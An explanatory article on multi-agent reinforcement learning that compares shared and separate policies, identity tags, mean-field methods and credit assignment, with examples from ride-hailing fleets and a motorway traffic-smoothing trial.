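With two taxis, the best shared policy still earns three-quarters of the maximum. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game in which this fraction shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the first half all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example.

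Separate policies can earn 1 every time. Under a shared policy that chooses 0 with probability θ, each of the two winning patterns needs n/2 zeros and n/2 ones, so the expected reward is

J(θ) = 2 · θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2)

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. A shared policy therefore wins with probability at most 2 · (1/4)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ. With four agents, two of the 16 equally likely patterns win, so the probability is 12.5%. With ten agents, two of the 1,024 patterns win, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

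The loss is so severe because the reward depends on which agents choose 0, and the policy cannot distinguish them. If any even split wins instead, the success rate falls much more slowly, since six of the 16 patterns win with four agents (37.5%) and 252 of the 1,024 win with ten (24.6%). If a roughly even split is enough, sharing parameters reduces the reward very little in a large population. When 1,000 copies toss fair coins, between 468 and 532 of them choose 0 about 95% of the time. One randomising policy is therefore enough to spread a fleet over two roads, but not for a team in which a particular member has to do a particular job. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another example of exponential loss, in which the same action has different meanings for two groups of agents.

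*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) offers a more general test. In its model, agents divide their effort among several tasks. One function scores each task from the agents' efforts, and another combines the scores into a team reward. The paper proves that if a task's score rises when the same total effort is spread less evenly over the agents, a team of differing agents can generally beat a uniform one. If the score rises when the effort is spread more evenly, a team of differing agents has no advantage.

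Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to divide among four goals. A goal's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team reward is the lowest of the four scores. If every agent divides its effort equally, the team earns 1/4, but if each agent specializes in a different goal, the team earns 1. If a goal instead needs every agent, so that its score is the smallest effort any agent puts into it, a team of agents that all act the same way can do as well as any other. The original taxi game is like the first case, since a group that already has a taxi gains nothing from a second.

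### Giving the copies a way to differ

The usual solution is to add an identity tag to each agent's observation. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single policy can then do anything that separate policies can. Given separate policies π₁, …, π_N, define the shared policy as

π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o)

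where i is the tag. No two agents ever receive the same combination of observation and tag, so the definition never assigns two behaviours to one input. In the taxi game, the shared policy could be "taxi 1 drives people home, taxi 2 drives people to work", which earns 2.

The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), using agents that had to move to a landmark of their own colour but could not see that colour. The tag gave a shared network all the information it needed, yet the network's performance fell sharply with as few as three colours. Enlarging the network in proportion to the number of colours did not solve the problem. They concluded that updates for one agent interfere with what the network has learned for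 another.

Researchers have since looked for better ways to use the tag. *HyperMARL* (2024) reports that feeding the tag and the observation into the network together makes the interference much worse. It instead uses a shared network to generate a separate set of weights for each agent from its tag, and this method matched or beat fully separate networks. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) splits each network layer into directions and their strengths. All agents share the directions, but each learns which strengths to keep.

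*Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (October 2026) gives a different explanation for the difficulty. It trained one policy on tasks with up to 20 phases that each required a different behaviour. Neither removing conflicts between gradients nor adding parameters closed the gap with separate policies. The paper attributes the gap mainly to dilution. If M behaviours have unrelated gradients of equal size, the average gradient has a cosine similarity of only 1/√M with each of them, so every update does little for any one behaviour. The measured similarity fell from 0.675 with two phases to 0.195 with 20, compared with 0.71 and 0.22 from the formula. The phases belonged to one task rather than to separate agents, but a network that has to behave differently for each tag may well face the same problem.

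Tags also tie a policy to the size of the population. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) notes that the common form of tag, a list with one position per agent, fixes the size of the network's input. A policy trained with 100 tags has no input for agent 101. Tagging agents by role avoids this, but someone then has to assign the roles.

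Agents may not need a tag if they can see enough. When Amir and colleagues let agents with identical networks sense one another, the agents learned to act differently and the advantage of separate networks disappeared. Even private information that has nothing to do with identity can help a little. In another game from Emmons and colleagues, two robots reach a resource that only one can use, and each privately values it at 6 or 4 with equal probability. If both are cautious, one of them gets it at random. A single aggressive robot takes it, and two aggressive robots destroy it. The best shared policy is to be aggressive one time in six when the value is 6, and otherwise cautious. It earns about 5.04, compared with 5 if both are always cautious and 5.25 if only robot 1 may be aggressive and only when it values the resource at 6. (Emmons and colleagues print 4.28 for the shared policy, but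 their own payoffs give 5.04.)

Randomness is the simplest way to make copies differ. Independent coin tosses raise the taxis' payoff from 1 to 1.5, and a single exchange of messages can provide nearly all of the remaining gain. Each taxi draws a random number and sends it to the other, and the taxi with the higher number takes the home trip. If the numbers have ten binary digits, the taxis tie once in 1,024 times. If they toss coins after a tie, the expected payoff is about 1.9995, with one policy and no tags.

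The draws have to be independent, though. If two copies start from the same random seed, they make the same choice and the payoff falls back to 1. The same happens if, after training, the developer has each copy take its most probable action instead of choosing at random.

### Sharing only within groups

A compromise is to train a few policies, each shared by several agents. Emmons and colleagues give an example with four identical robots at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests stands at each corner and can reach the robot there and the two next to it. A group is worth 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 if it can get no drink. If all the robots share a policy, they do best to hold drink about 59% of the time, for an expected total of 6.63. With one policy for each pair of opposite corners, one pair holds food and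 the other drink, for a total of 8, the highest possible.

Christianos and colleagues form the groups automatically. Before the main training, the agents act at random while a network learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward. The network receives the agent's current observation, its action and a short code that depends only on the agent's identity. Since the code can carry only information about the agent, agents with similar codes should have similar abilities and goals. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the agents by their codes, and each group trains its own network.

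The table compares this method with three alternatives on four tasks. The figures are the best total returns during training, and higher is better.

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with tags | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured landmarks (30 agents, 5 types) | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse (16 robots, 2 types) | 0.33 | 1.03 | 21.30 | 32.27 |
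| Foraging (12 agents, 3 types) | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft battle (10 units, 3 types) | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

A single network without tags could not succeed at the landmark task because an agent could not know where to go. Separate networks did well there but failed in the warehouse, where a robot earns a reward only when it delivers the right shelf. Such rewards are rare, and a shared network can learn from every robot's successes. Training by groups performed best in every row of the table, although its lead over tags in StarCraft was smaller than the variation between runs. With 30 agents, it took just over half as long as training separate networks. With 200 agents, separate networks required too many resources to train at all.

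The method clusters agents by their abilities and rewards. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that agents with the same abilities and rewards may still need different roles, which the clustering would miss. It would put both taxis in one group, and they would still choose at random.

### Shared and separate networks in larger tests

Despite its limits, full parameter sharing often works better than training separate networks. Yu and colleagues compared the two on ten StarCraft maps using MAPPO, their multi-agent version of PPO, and sharing gave the higher median win rate on all ten. The difference was under one percentage point on two easy maps, but it was large on two hard ones. The win rate was 90.6% with sharing and 13.0% without it on one, and 88.3% with sharing and 11.4% without it on the other. The shared network learned from every unit's experience, and it could still make units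 act differently because each one observed its own surroundings and received an identity tag.

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) found a similar but weaker pattern across nine algorithms. Sharing parameters improved the average return in every environment except the matrix games, which are small games defined by a payoff table, like the taxi game. The average differences did not appear to be statistically significant, but gains were clearer on some tasks, especially those with rare rewards.

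Separate networks have their own problem if they all update at the same time. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. The reward is 2 if they differ, 0 if both choose 0 and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each currently chooses 0 with probability 0.7. Either agent would then expect a reward of 1.1 from choosing 1 and 0.6 from choosing 0. If both switch to 1 in the same update, they receive the lowest reward, −1.

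Their method, HAPPO, avoids this by updating the agents one at a time in random order, so each update accounts for the earlier ones. Without sharing parameters, it matched or exceeded the win rates of MAPPO and the other methods tested on StarCraft. The large gaps that Yu and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to how their separate networks were trained. When Zhong and colleagues added parameter sharing to HAPPO on a simulated walking robot, with two or six agents controlling different joints, it converged to worse policies.

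*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to language models, with 36 training runs on mathematics and programming problems. In one of its three set-ups, three copies of a model propose answers and a fourth call decides on a final one. Either all the roles trained one set of added weights, or each type of role trained its own. In nearly every pair of runs, the run with separate weights learned faster, and it usually reached a higher peak, although some of the runs with separate weights later declined.

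Much of the disadvantage of sharing weights came from how the training method averages the loss. It averages over the tokens (word fragments) of each output, so a short output counts as much as a long one, and each token in a 20-token verdict has 100 times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token solution. On the mathematics problems, the role that made the final decision wrote much shorter outputs and contributed far more than its share of the gradient, while the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles by length in one test, the shared weights learned almost as fast as separate ones and peaked at about the same level, but they also declined afterwards. Each configuration had only one run, so small differences between them are unreliable.

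### When no action is to blame

Suppose both taxis drive to the home group and the people going to work are stranded. Removing either taxi from the record leaves the payoff at 1, so each taxi's difference reward is 0. Neither taxi made a bad choice, because both trips had the same expected payoff when it chose. The reward is also correct, since it counts exactly the groups that travel, and the policy is the best one that two indistinguishable taxis can share. The requirement that both taxis behave alike stranded the second group. Better credit assignment would not have prevented this, because no action was wrongly rewarded.

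A developer can test for this by retraining the copies with tags or separate networks, which lifts the requirement, and checking whether the result improves. If it does, the copies need some way to differ, such as a role or a message, and changing the reward is unlikely to help. If it doesn't, the requirement may still be the problem. Retraining a single taxi would show no gain even though a payoff of 2 is possible. Separate networks can also fail for unrelated reasons, as they did in the warehouse, where they scored far below a single network with tags.

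## Ride-hailing fleets: replacing thousands of copies with their average

A ride-hailing company needs about the right number of cars in each district, and it rarely matters which cars they are. Copies of a single policy can provide this by choosing districts at random with the right probabilities, but those probabilities are hard to learn. If every idle car heads for the district with the most valuable orders, most of them find no passenger, although each would have done well if the others had stayed away.

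*Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with records from Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Its simulator divided Chengdu into 504 hexagonal cells and the day into 144 ten-minute intervals. An average of 5,356 cars were idle in each interval. Each was an agent that could stay in its cell or move to one of the six neighbouring cells.

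All the cars shared the same networks. Each car observed the number of idle cars and orders in every cell, the time of day and its own cell, so two cars in the same cell always chose with the same probabilities. In the version that combined a policy with a critic, the critic estimated the value of being in each cell, and cars could not move to a cell with a lower value than their own. The rule kept cars from swapping places and cut the number of moves by about a third, while hardly changing the value of the orders served.

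Each car's reward was the average revenue of the cars arriving in its cell. If two cars arrived where there was one order worth 10, each received 5. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also gave every car the cell's whole revenue, so both would receive 10. In the table, a day without repositioning scores 100.

| Method | Value of orders served | Share of orders served |
|---|---|---|
| No repositioning | 100.00 | 81.8% |
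| Random moves | 105.68 | 86.5% |
| Moves weighted towards cells with high past revenue | 108.49 | 90.2% |
| Deep Q-learning with a shared network | 114.06 | 93.0% |
| Policy and critic, whole revenue as reward | 105.75 | 88.1% |
| Policy and critic, average revenue as reward | 115.27 | 95.0% |

With the whole revenue as the reward, the trained policy did no better than random moves. Ten cars that share one order each receive credit for all of it, so nothing discourages an eleventh from coming. (The score for deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and usually picks the highest, is flattering, because it averages the best three of six runs.)

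### Average revenue and added revenue

The averaged reward works well here, but Lin and colleagues show that it can still lead cars to choose a worse plan. Two cars are in a cell with an order worth 10, and a neighbouring cell has an order worth 100. The best plan is to send one car next door, which earns the fleet 110. But a car that stays receives only 10, while each car receives 50 if both go, so both go and the fleet earns 100.

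The reward is only part of the problem in this example. The two cars observe the same thing, so a shared policy sends each of them next door with the same probability p. The expected revenue is

100p² + 110 · 2p(1 − p) + 10(1 − p)² = 10 + 200p − 110p²

which peaks at about 100.9 when p = 10/11. Better credit would add 0.9, and the other 9.1 is out of reach until the cars have some way to differ, like the two taxis.

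Scaled up a thousand times, the example has 2,000 cars, 1,000 orders worth 100 and 1,000 orders worth 10. Under the averaged reward, all the cars still go next door because each receives 50 there, and the fleet earns 100,000 out of a possible 110,000. A shared policy that tosses a fair coin would earn about 109,000, so in this larger fleet the averaged reward accounts for about 9,000 of the 10,000 lost.

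In Lin and colleagues' last method, a central planner uses the learned cell values to decide how many cars to send where, with a penalty if the number sent to a group of cells differs from the number of orders expected there. The cars no longer choose for themselves, so they don't need coin tosses. When every move cost 0.6 yuan in fuel, this method raised the score from 112.70 to 113.60 with a quarter fewer moves.

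### A road that is worth less the more copies use it

A simpler example shows what the averaged reward leaves out. Each copy in a large population decides whether to take a road. If a share m of them takes it, each driver receives a reward of 1 − m, and each copy that stays home receives 0.

Suppose training rewards each copy with its own payoff. Driving beats staying at home whenever m is below 1, so every update makes driving more likely, until m reaches 1 and no copy gains anything. The average payoff across all copies is m(1 − m). Training on the total payoff would instead bring m to 1/2, where the average payoff is 1/4.

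The slope of m(1 − m) gives the value to the population of one more driver:

1 − 2m = (1 − m) + (−m)

The first term is the driver's own payoff. The second is an externality, the effect of an agent's action on the payoffs of others. With N copies, one more driver raises the share on the road by 1/N. This lowers the payoff of each of the mN drivers on the road by 1/N, for a total loss of m.

The difference reward, which compares the total with what it would have been had one copy taken a default action, includes both terms. With n drivers the total is G(n) = n(1 − n/N). If the default is staying at home, a driver receives

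G(n) − G(n − 1) = 1 − 2m + 1/N

which approaches 1 − 2m as the population grows. In a city with many roads, the driver's choice affects only the road it takes. The other roads cancel, as *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes for congestion problems generally, so the calculation needs figures for one road only.

When each copy learns from its own reward, the shared gradient also leaves out externalities. If one copy drives with probability p and the rest drive with probability q, that copy's expected payoff in a large population is p(1 − q). The slope with respect to p is 1 − q, which comes from the own-effect terms, and the slope with respect to q is −p, which comes from the cross-effect terms. When all the copies share the policy, p and q both equal m, and the slopes add up to 1 − 2m.

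A trial with one car can therefore look very good when the policy is already optimal. At m = 1/2, a single car gains 1/2 for each extra trip, while the fleet as a whole gains nothing by driving slightly more. To measure the policy effect, an operator would have to switch a whole city at once. The operator could also correct the payoff by charging each driver a toll of 1/2. Copies trained on their own payoff minus the toll would stop at m = 1/2, since driving is then worth the same as staying at home.

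### Mean-field games and mean-field control

A driver's payoff in this example depends on how many others drive but not on which ones. Mean-field methods rely on this property. If copies are interchangeable, the outcome depends only on how many of them take each action in each situation. A thousand cars in one cell with seven possible moves can make 7¹⁰⁰⁰ different combinations of choices, but seven numbers, the share of cars making each move, are enough to describe the result.

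In a large population these shares also become predictable. If a policy sends each car north with probability 30% and the cars choose independently, close to 30% of them will go north. One car among thousands can hardly change the shares, so it can treat them as given, much as a commuter treats traffic. Its problem is then to choose well against a fixed distribution of the other cars' actions.

Write V(π, μ) for the expected payoff of one copy that follows policy π when the population's situations and actions have the distribution μ. Write μ(π) for the distribution that results when every copy follows π. A mean-field game models a very large population in which each member optimises its own payoff against the average behaviour. Its solution is a policy π* that is the best response to the distribution it produces:

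V(π*, μ(π*)) ≥ V(π, μ(π*)) for every π

Mean-field control uses the same model but chooses one policy for everybody to maximise the total payoff, or equivalently the average:

maximise V(π, μ(π)) over π

The game holds μ fixed when one copy changes π, while the control problem lets μ change along with π. For the road, the solution is m = 1 in the game and m = 1/2 in the control problem.

A company that owns a fleet faces a control problem, because one release changes every car. But if it trains the shared policy on each car's own reward, it looks for a solution to the game instead. This is the large-population version of what Vadori and colleagues proved about pooled gradients.

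### Learning against the average action

The theory of mean-field games dates from around 2006 and usually assumes a known model of the environment. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to learn without one. Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q, the expected return of an action in a given state. With many agents, Q depends on every agent's action, and the number of combinations soon makes Q impossible to learn.

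Yang and colleagues first assume that agent j's value is an average of terms that each involve one neighbour k:

Q(s, a) = (1/N) Σₖ Q(s, aⱼ, aₖ)

Yang and colleagues then write each action as a list with a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for every other action. The average of the neighbours' lists, ā, gives the share of neighbours that took each action. Each neighbour's action equals ā plus a deviation. If we expand Q around ā, the first-order terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. That leaves Q(s, aⱼ, ā) and second-order terms, which they bound and drop.

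With a finite set of actions, the same result follows more directly, because an average of pairwise terms is already a sum over actions, weighted by the share of neighbours taking each one. The restrictive assumption in the method's derivation is therefore the first, that neighbours affect an agent one at a time. It rules out effects that need several neighbours together, though a neural network that receives ā as an input can still learn some of them.

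After each step, the learner updates its estimate with

Qₜ₊₁(s, aⱼ, ā) = (1 − α) Qₜ(s, aⱼ, ā) + α [rⱼ + γ vₜ(s′)]

Here α is the learning rate, rⱼ is agent j's reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and vₜ(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, averaged over what agent j and its neighbours are likely to do there. For example, in a game with no next state, an agent might earn 2 for pointing the same way as all four neighbours. With α = 0.1, that reward raises an estimate of 0.82 to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82) ≈ 0.94.

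One difficulty is circular. The average action depends on what the agents choose, and, as *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, their choices depend on the average action. The usual solution is to use the average from the previous step. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on the same method, gives the policy as

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Qₜ(s, a, āₜ₋₁))

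so that actions with higher estimates are more likely, and a larger β favours the best one more strongly.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a congestion task. Each agent is a traffic controller that releases between zero and nine vehicles onto a main road, and the score rises with the total until the road is too crowded. With 100 controllers, all the methods did well. With 500 and 1,000, the two mean-field methods still learned a good allocation, while the four alternatives failed to learn at all. The advantage was less consistent in simulated battles between armies of 64. Mean-field Q-learning beat ordinary Q-learning, but the mean-field version that trained a policy and a critic did far worse than ordinary Q-learning.

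However, knowing what the others do doesn't give an agent credit for its effect on them. The update uses rⱼ, which omits the externality if it is the agent's own payoff. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to those of a Nash equilibrium under strong assumptions. One is that every game met during training has one of two kinds of equilibrium. The first kind gives the agents the best result they could jointly achieve. In the second, no agent gains by being the only one to leave, and no agent loses if the others leave. The road has an equilibrium of the second kind, in which everybody drives. An accurate estimate of 1 − m for driving leads the copies to it.

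*Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to about 7,000 simulated drivers choosing among nearby orders, again with data from Didi. It defines the average action as the number of drivers arriving in a neighbourhood divided by the number of orders there, so two drivers and three orders give 2/3. Only the critic receives this number, so the drivers do not need it after training.

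Li and colleagues found that giving priority to expensive orders raised the total value of orders served in a day by 4.78% over random assignment. Shared networks without the average raised it by 6.27%, and adding the average brought the gain to 7.78%. Both learned versions rewarded each driver with its own income, because Li and colleagues expected one driver's effect to be hard to detect in the fleet's total income. To discourage greedy behavior, they added a small bonus for destinations with more orders than drivers and a penalty for those with more drivers than orders. These adjustments act as a rough toll, but their size was set by hand and may not match the true externality.

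### Credit from counts

*Credit assignment for collective multiagent RL with global rewards* (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau, 2018) studies populations in which agents affect one another through their numbers rather than their identities, and the whole system receives a single reward that does not split into individual shares. Their earlier paper, *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning*, had trained its critic on local rewards.

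Let n(s, a) be the number of copies that take action a in situation s. The table of these counts contains everything that matters about an interchangeable population, so the critic can predict the global return Q(n) from the table alone. Removing one copy lowers one count by 1, and its difference reward is therefore

Q(n) − Q(n with n(s, a) reduced by 1) ≈ ∂Q/∂n(s, a)

The derivative on the right is the slope of the critic's prediction as that count changes. One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every entry in the table, and every copy with the same situation and action receives the same credit. The number of slopes depends only on the number of situations and actions, not on the population size. In the road example, the slope of n(1 − n/N) is 1 − 2m, which includes the externality.

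Nguyen and colleagues' method found significantly better solutions than earlier methods did in simulations of a taxi fleet, police patrols and movement on a grid when the reward was global. But in a published review of the paper, a conference reviewer objected that the derivative is not well defined because counts are whole numbers, and that the method relies on a large population without establishing how large it must be.

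The first objection is less serious than it sounds, because a neural network accepts fractions as inputs and so has a slope even though no fraction of a car exists. The second objection still applies, because this slope has to match the effect of removing one whole copy. On the road, the slope and that effect differ by 1/N, which is 0.001 with 1,000 copies but 0.1 with ten. The critic also has to learn the right slope, not only the right total, and it could fail at this in the same way as Moghaddasi's wildfire critics.

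### Paying every copy for the whole result

Another way to include the externalities is to reward every copy with the global result and accept the noise. Ke, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Optimizing Online Matching for Ride-Sourcing Services with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with passengers' requests as the agents. All the requests share one network, and each repeatedly decides whether to accept a match now or wait in case a closer driver appears.

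In a small simulated area where each ride request was an agent, agents trained on the average reward of all requests scored 302.4, almost the same as matching everyone immediately with no learning (302.2). Agents trained on their own reward, which ignored their effects on other requests, scored 371.1. Mixtures of the two rewards scored in between. Ke and colleagues suggest that the common reward gave each agent too weak a signal, and that agents trained on it became "lazy" and always asked for a match at once.

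Hoppe, Enders and colleagues (2023), in *Global Rewards in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, combined the global reward with counterfactual credit. Their simulator replays taxi trips from Manhattan in 2015 as requests to a company that operates driverless cars. Each pairing of a car with a request is an agent that accepts or rejects the trip. All the pairings share one policy, and a central matching step then ensures that no car or request is assigned twice. In the existing method, each pairing learned from the profit on its own trip. Hoppe and colleagues instead trained a critic to predict the company's total profit and calculated credit with COMA, which subtracts the average value of an agent's possible actions from the value of the action it took.

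At first this taught the policy nothing. COMA normally learns from the one action that an agent happened to take. Hoppe and colleagues' training method averages over all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by their probabilities, and the weighted average of COMA's credit is always zero:

Σₐ π(a) [Q(a) − Σ_b π(b) Q(b)] = 0

They therefore changed the weights in the subtracted sum. The weights were equal at first, and later in training they came from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

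The new subtracted term doesn't help either, at least in the formula they give. It does not depend on the parameters that the update is changing, so its gradient is zero. What remains, apart from a term that encourages random choices, is

∇π(accept) · [Q(accept) − Q(reject)]

This already compares two possible actions with the other agents' actions held fixed, so the credit is counterfactual without a baseline. The improvement over the existing method must therefore come from the critic trained on total profit, or from how Hoppe and colleagues introduced it.

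The final method starts with each pairing's own profit and gradually shifts the weight to the global reward, the fleet's total profit. This gradual shift was important in large fleets. With 18 or 24 cars, a third of the runs that used only the global reward failed to converge, and with 100 cars none converged. The table shows the final method's average gain in profit over training on own profits alone.

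| Cars | Zones | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | −0.2% | 0.52 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 18 | 11 | 0.2% | 0.22 |
| 24 | 11 | 1.9% | below 0.01 |
| 100 | 38 | 0.6% | below 0.01 |

The largest gain on a single day was 6%. A fleet of six cars was almost always busy, which left little to improve. With 24 cars, the decisions of the policies trained on total profit depended more on where a trip would leave the car. The own-profit policy turned down 16.4% of profitable trips to zones without a car and 20.2% of those to zones with more than two, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. For the policy trained only on total profit, the gap was 6.4 points. One would expect this behaviour from a policy that takes account of crowding, but it had little effect on profit. One reason may be that the central matching step already prevents the worst collisions, such as ten cars accepting the same request.

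### How closely the average describes a real fleet

Mean-field methods replace a finite population with an infinite one. For a single decision the error is easy to bound. If N copies each drive with probability p and choose independently, the share that drives has an average of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N), which is at most 1/(2√N). Suppose also that effects are smooth, so that a change of x in the share changes a payoff by no more than Lx, for some constant L. Using p in place of the actual share then changes the expected payoff by at most

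L / (2√N)

With L = 1, this is 0.05 for 100 copies and 0.005 for 10,000.

The standard theorems extend the result to many steps. If every copy in a population of N follows the solution of the mean-field game, no copy can gain more than about C/√N by changing its policy alone. The solution of the control problem earns an average payoff within about C/√N of the best shared policy's payoff. The constant C depends on how sharply payoffs and movements respond to the shares, and generally grows with the number of steps. The theorems assume interchangeable copies, smooth effects, and random choices that are independent once everyone's situation is known.

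The error can be much smaller than the bound. On the road, the exact average payoff is (1 − 1/N) · p(1 − p), so 1,000 copies with p = 1/2 earn 0.24975 instead of 0.25.

The smoothness assumption fails when the reward has a threshold. Suppose each driver gains 1 if at most half the copies drive, but the road jams and everyone gains 0 if more do. In an infinite population, p = 1/2 puts exactly half the copies on the road, for an average reward of 0.5. In a finite population, more than half the copies drive about half the time, so the average is only about 0.25, however many copies there are. A thousand copies would do much better with p = 0.45, which almost never causes a jam and gives an average of about 0.45. The difference reward doesn't help once the number of drivers is well above the threshold. If 600 of the 1,000 copies drive, removing any one of them leaves the road jammed, so all 600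 receive 0.

Even in a large population, the average can be a poor guide when each copy meets only a few others. If a copy's payoff depends on four neighbours who each drive with probability 1/2, the share who drive has a standard deviation of 0.25, whatever the population size. Yang and colleagues average over an agent's own neighbours for this reason, but an average of four is still noisy. The problem is milder in Lin and colleagues' fleet, where 5,356 idle cars spread over 504 cells come to fewer than 11 per cell. A random count of that size typically varies by about 30%, which may be part of why central planning improved on cars that chose for themselves. The mean action can also hide these local differences. As *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* points out, it does not include the distribution of the agents' states, so it can show that 30% of cars are heading north without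 showing where they started.

Adding copies does not average out a shock that reaches all of them. If every copy follows the same traffic forecast, each can still drive with probability 1/2, but the share on the road is always 0 or 1, so the average payoff is 0 instead of 1/4. A mean-field model can account for this by keeping a separate distribution for each possible forecast, if the designer knows the copies share one. Copies of a single model are especially exposed to such shocks because any input they all receive tends to move them in the same direction.

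## Two fleets of automated cars: a motorway trial and a city blackout

The ride-hailing policies described above ran only in simulators. In November 2022, researchers tested a learned policy on a public road, using 100 cars with modified cruise control in the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to damp stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic without any accident or roadworks. One driver brakes a little, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards along the road. A car that leaves a larger gap and holds a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave before it reaches the cars behind.

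The CIRCLES consortium, whose main partners are four American universities, ran the trial. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central speed planner used live traffic data, with a delay of about three minutes, to suggest a target speed for each stretch of road. A controller in each car then determined how to follow the suggestion. In 97 of the 100 cars, this was a neural network trained with PPO. Its inputs were the car's speed, the target speed, the current cruise-control settings and whether a vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead. Its outputs were new settings for speed and following distance, which a small computer applied by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons.

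### Training one car at a time

The training simulator had one lane and one automated car. The lead vehicle replayed a drive the researchers had recorded on the same motorway. The automated car followed it, and was followed in turn by a line of simulated human drivers whose settings made traffic waves grow. The simulator ran at 2,000 steps per second, whereas simulating the whole motorway would have required thousands of vehicles.

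The reward at each step was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v*)² − (c₃/n) Σᵢ Eᵢ − c₄g

Here a is the automated car's acceleration, v its speed and v* the planner's target speed. Eᵢ is the rate at which vehicle i burns fuel, g is 1 if the gap to the car in front is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the c's are weights. Without the gap penalty, a car could save fuel by stopping or by falling far behind.

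The reward's fuel term averages over the line of vehicles, so the policy received credit for calming the traffic behind it as well as for its own savings. But the simulator contained no other copies, so training never measured how one copy's driving affects another's results. On the road, a copy may follow traffic that another copy has already smoothed.

Simulations of a closely related controller show how much this can matter. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained one automated car with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. They placed 8 or 20 copies evenly along a line of 200 vehicles. The table shows the gain in miles per gallon for all the traffic, compared with a line of only human drivers.

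| Copies among 200 vehicles | Lane changes | Mostly free-flowing traffic | Strong stop-and-go waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 4.3% | 20.0% |
| 20 | No | 7.3% | 29.0% |
| 8 | Yes | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| 20 | Yes | 8.4% | 18.6% |

In strong waves without lane changes, the first 8 copies add an average of 2.5 percentage points each, and the next 12 add only 0.75 each. With lane changes, the figures are 1.9 and 0.26. Each added copy contributes less as the fleet grows, presumably because there are fewer waves left to smooth. Multiplying a single car's benefit by the fleet size would therefore greatly overstate the fleet's benefit.

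The larger gaps also let fewer vehicles through. With 8 copies and lane changes, traffic flow in the strongest waves fell by 5%. Lichtlé and colleagues suggest multi-agent training as a next step, to make the policy robust to interactions between automated cars.

Before the trial, Lee and colleagues compared two versions of the speed planner and twelve controllers in simulations of waves, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic. They scored each combination on the fuel economy, flow and average speed of all the vehicles. This is a simple way to credit a whole policy, because it doesn't require working out which actions of which cars helped. However, it can only be used to choose among the candidates and doesn't show how to improve them.

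### Measuring the effect on the motorway

The researchers chose this road because 276 cameras cover about four miles of it, which let them reconstruct the path of every vehicle. Lee and colleagues divided the record into boxes of 10 seconds by 200 metres. For each box they added up the distance all the vehicles drove and the fuel they burned. They estimated the fuel from speeds and accelerations, using a model of each type of vehicle. Dividing fuel by distance gave a map of how efficiently the traffic as a whole used fuel. The measure includes the human drivers, whom the trial was mainly meant to benefit.

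The controllers were on 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. At about 8:25 on the first day, a patch of very high fuel use appeared where every experimental car had its controller switched off. The second day had no such cluster of inactive cars and no patch of similar size. Also on the first day, a traffic wave weakened as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive cars passed through, and weakened again when several active cars arrived.

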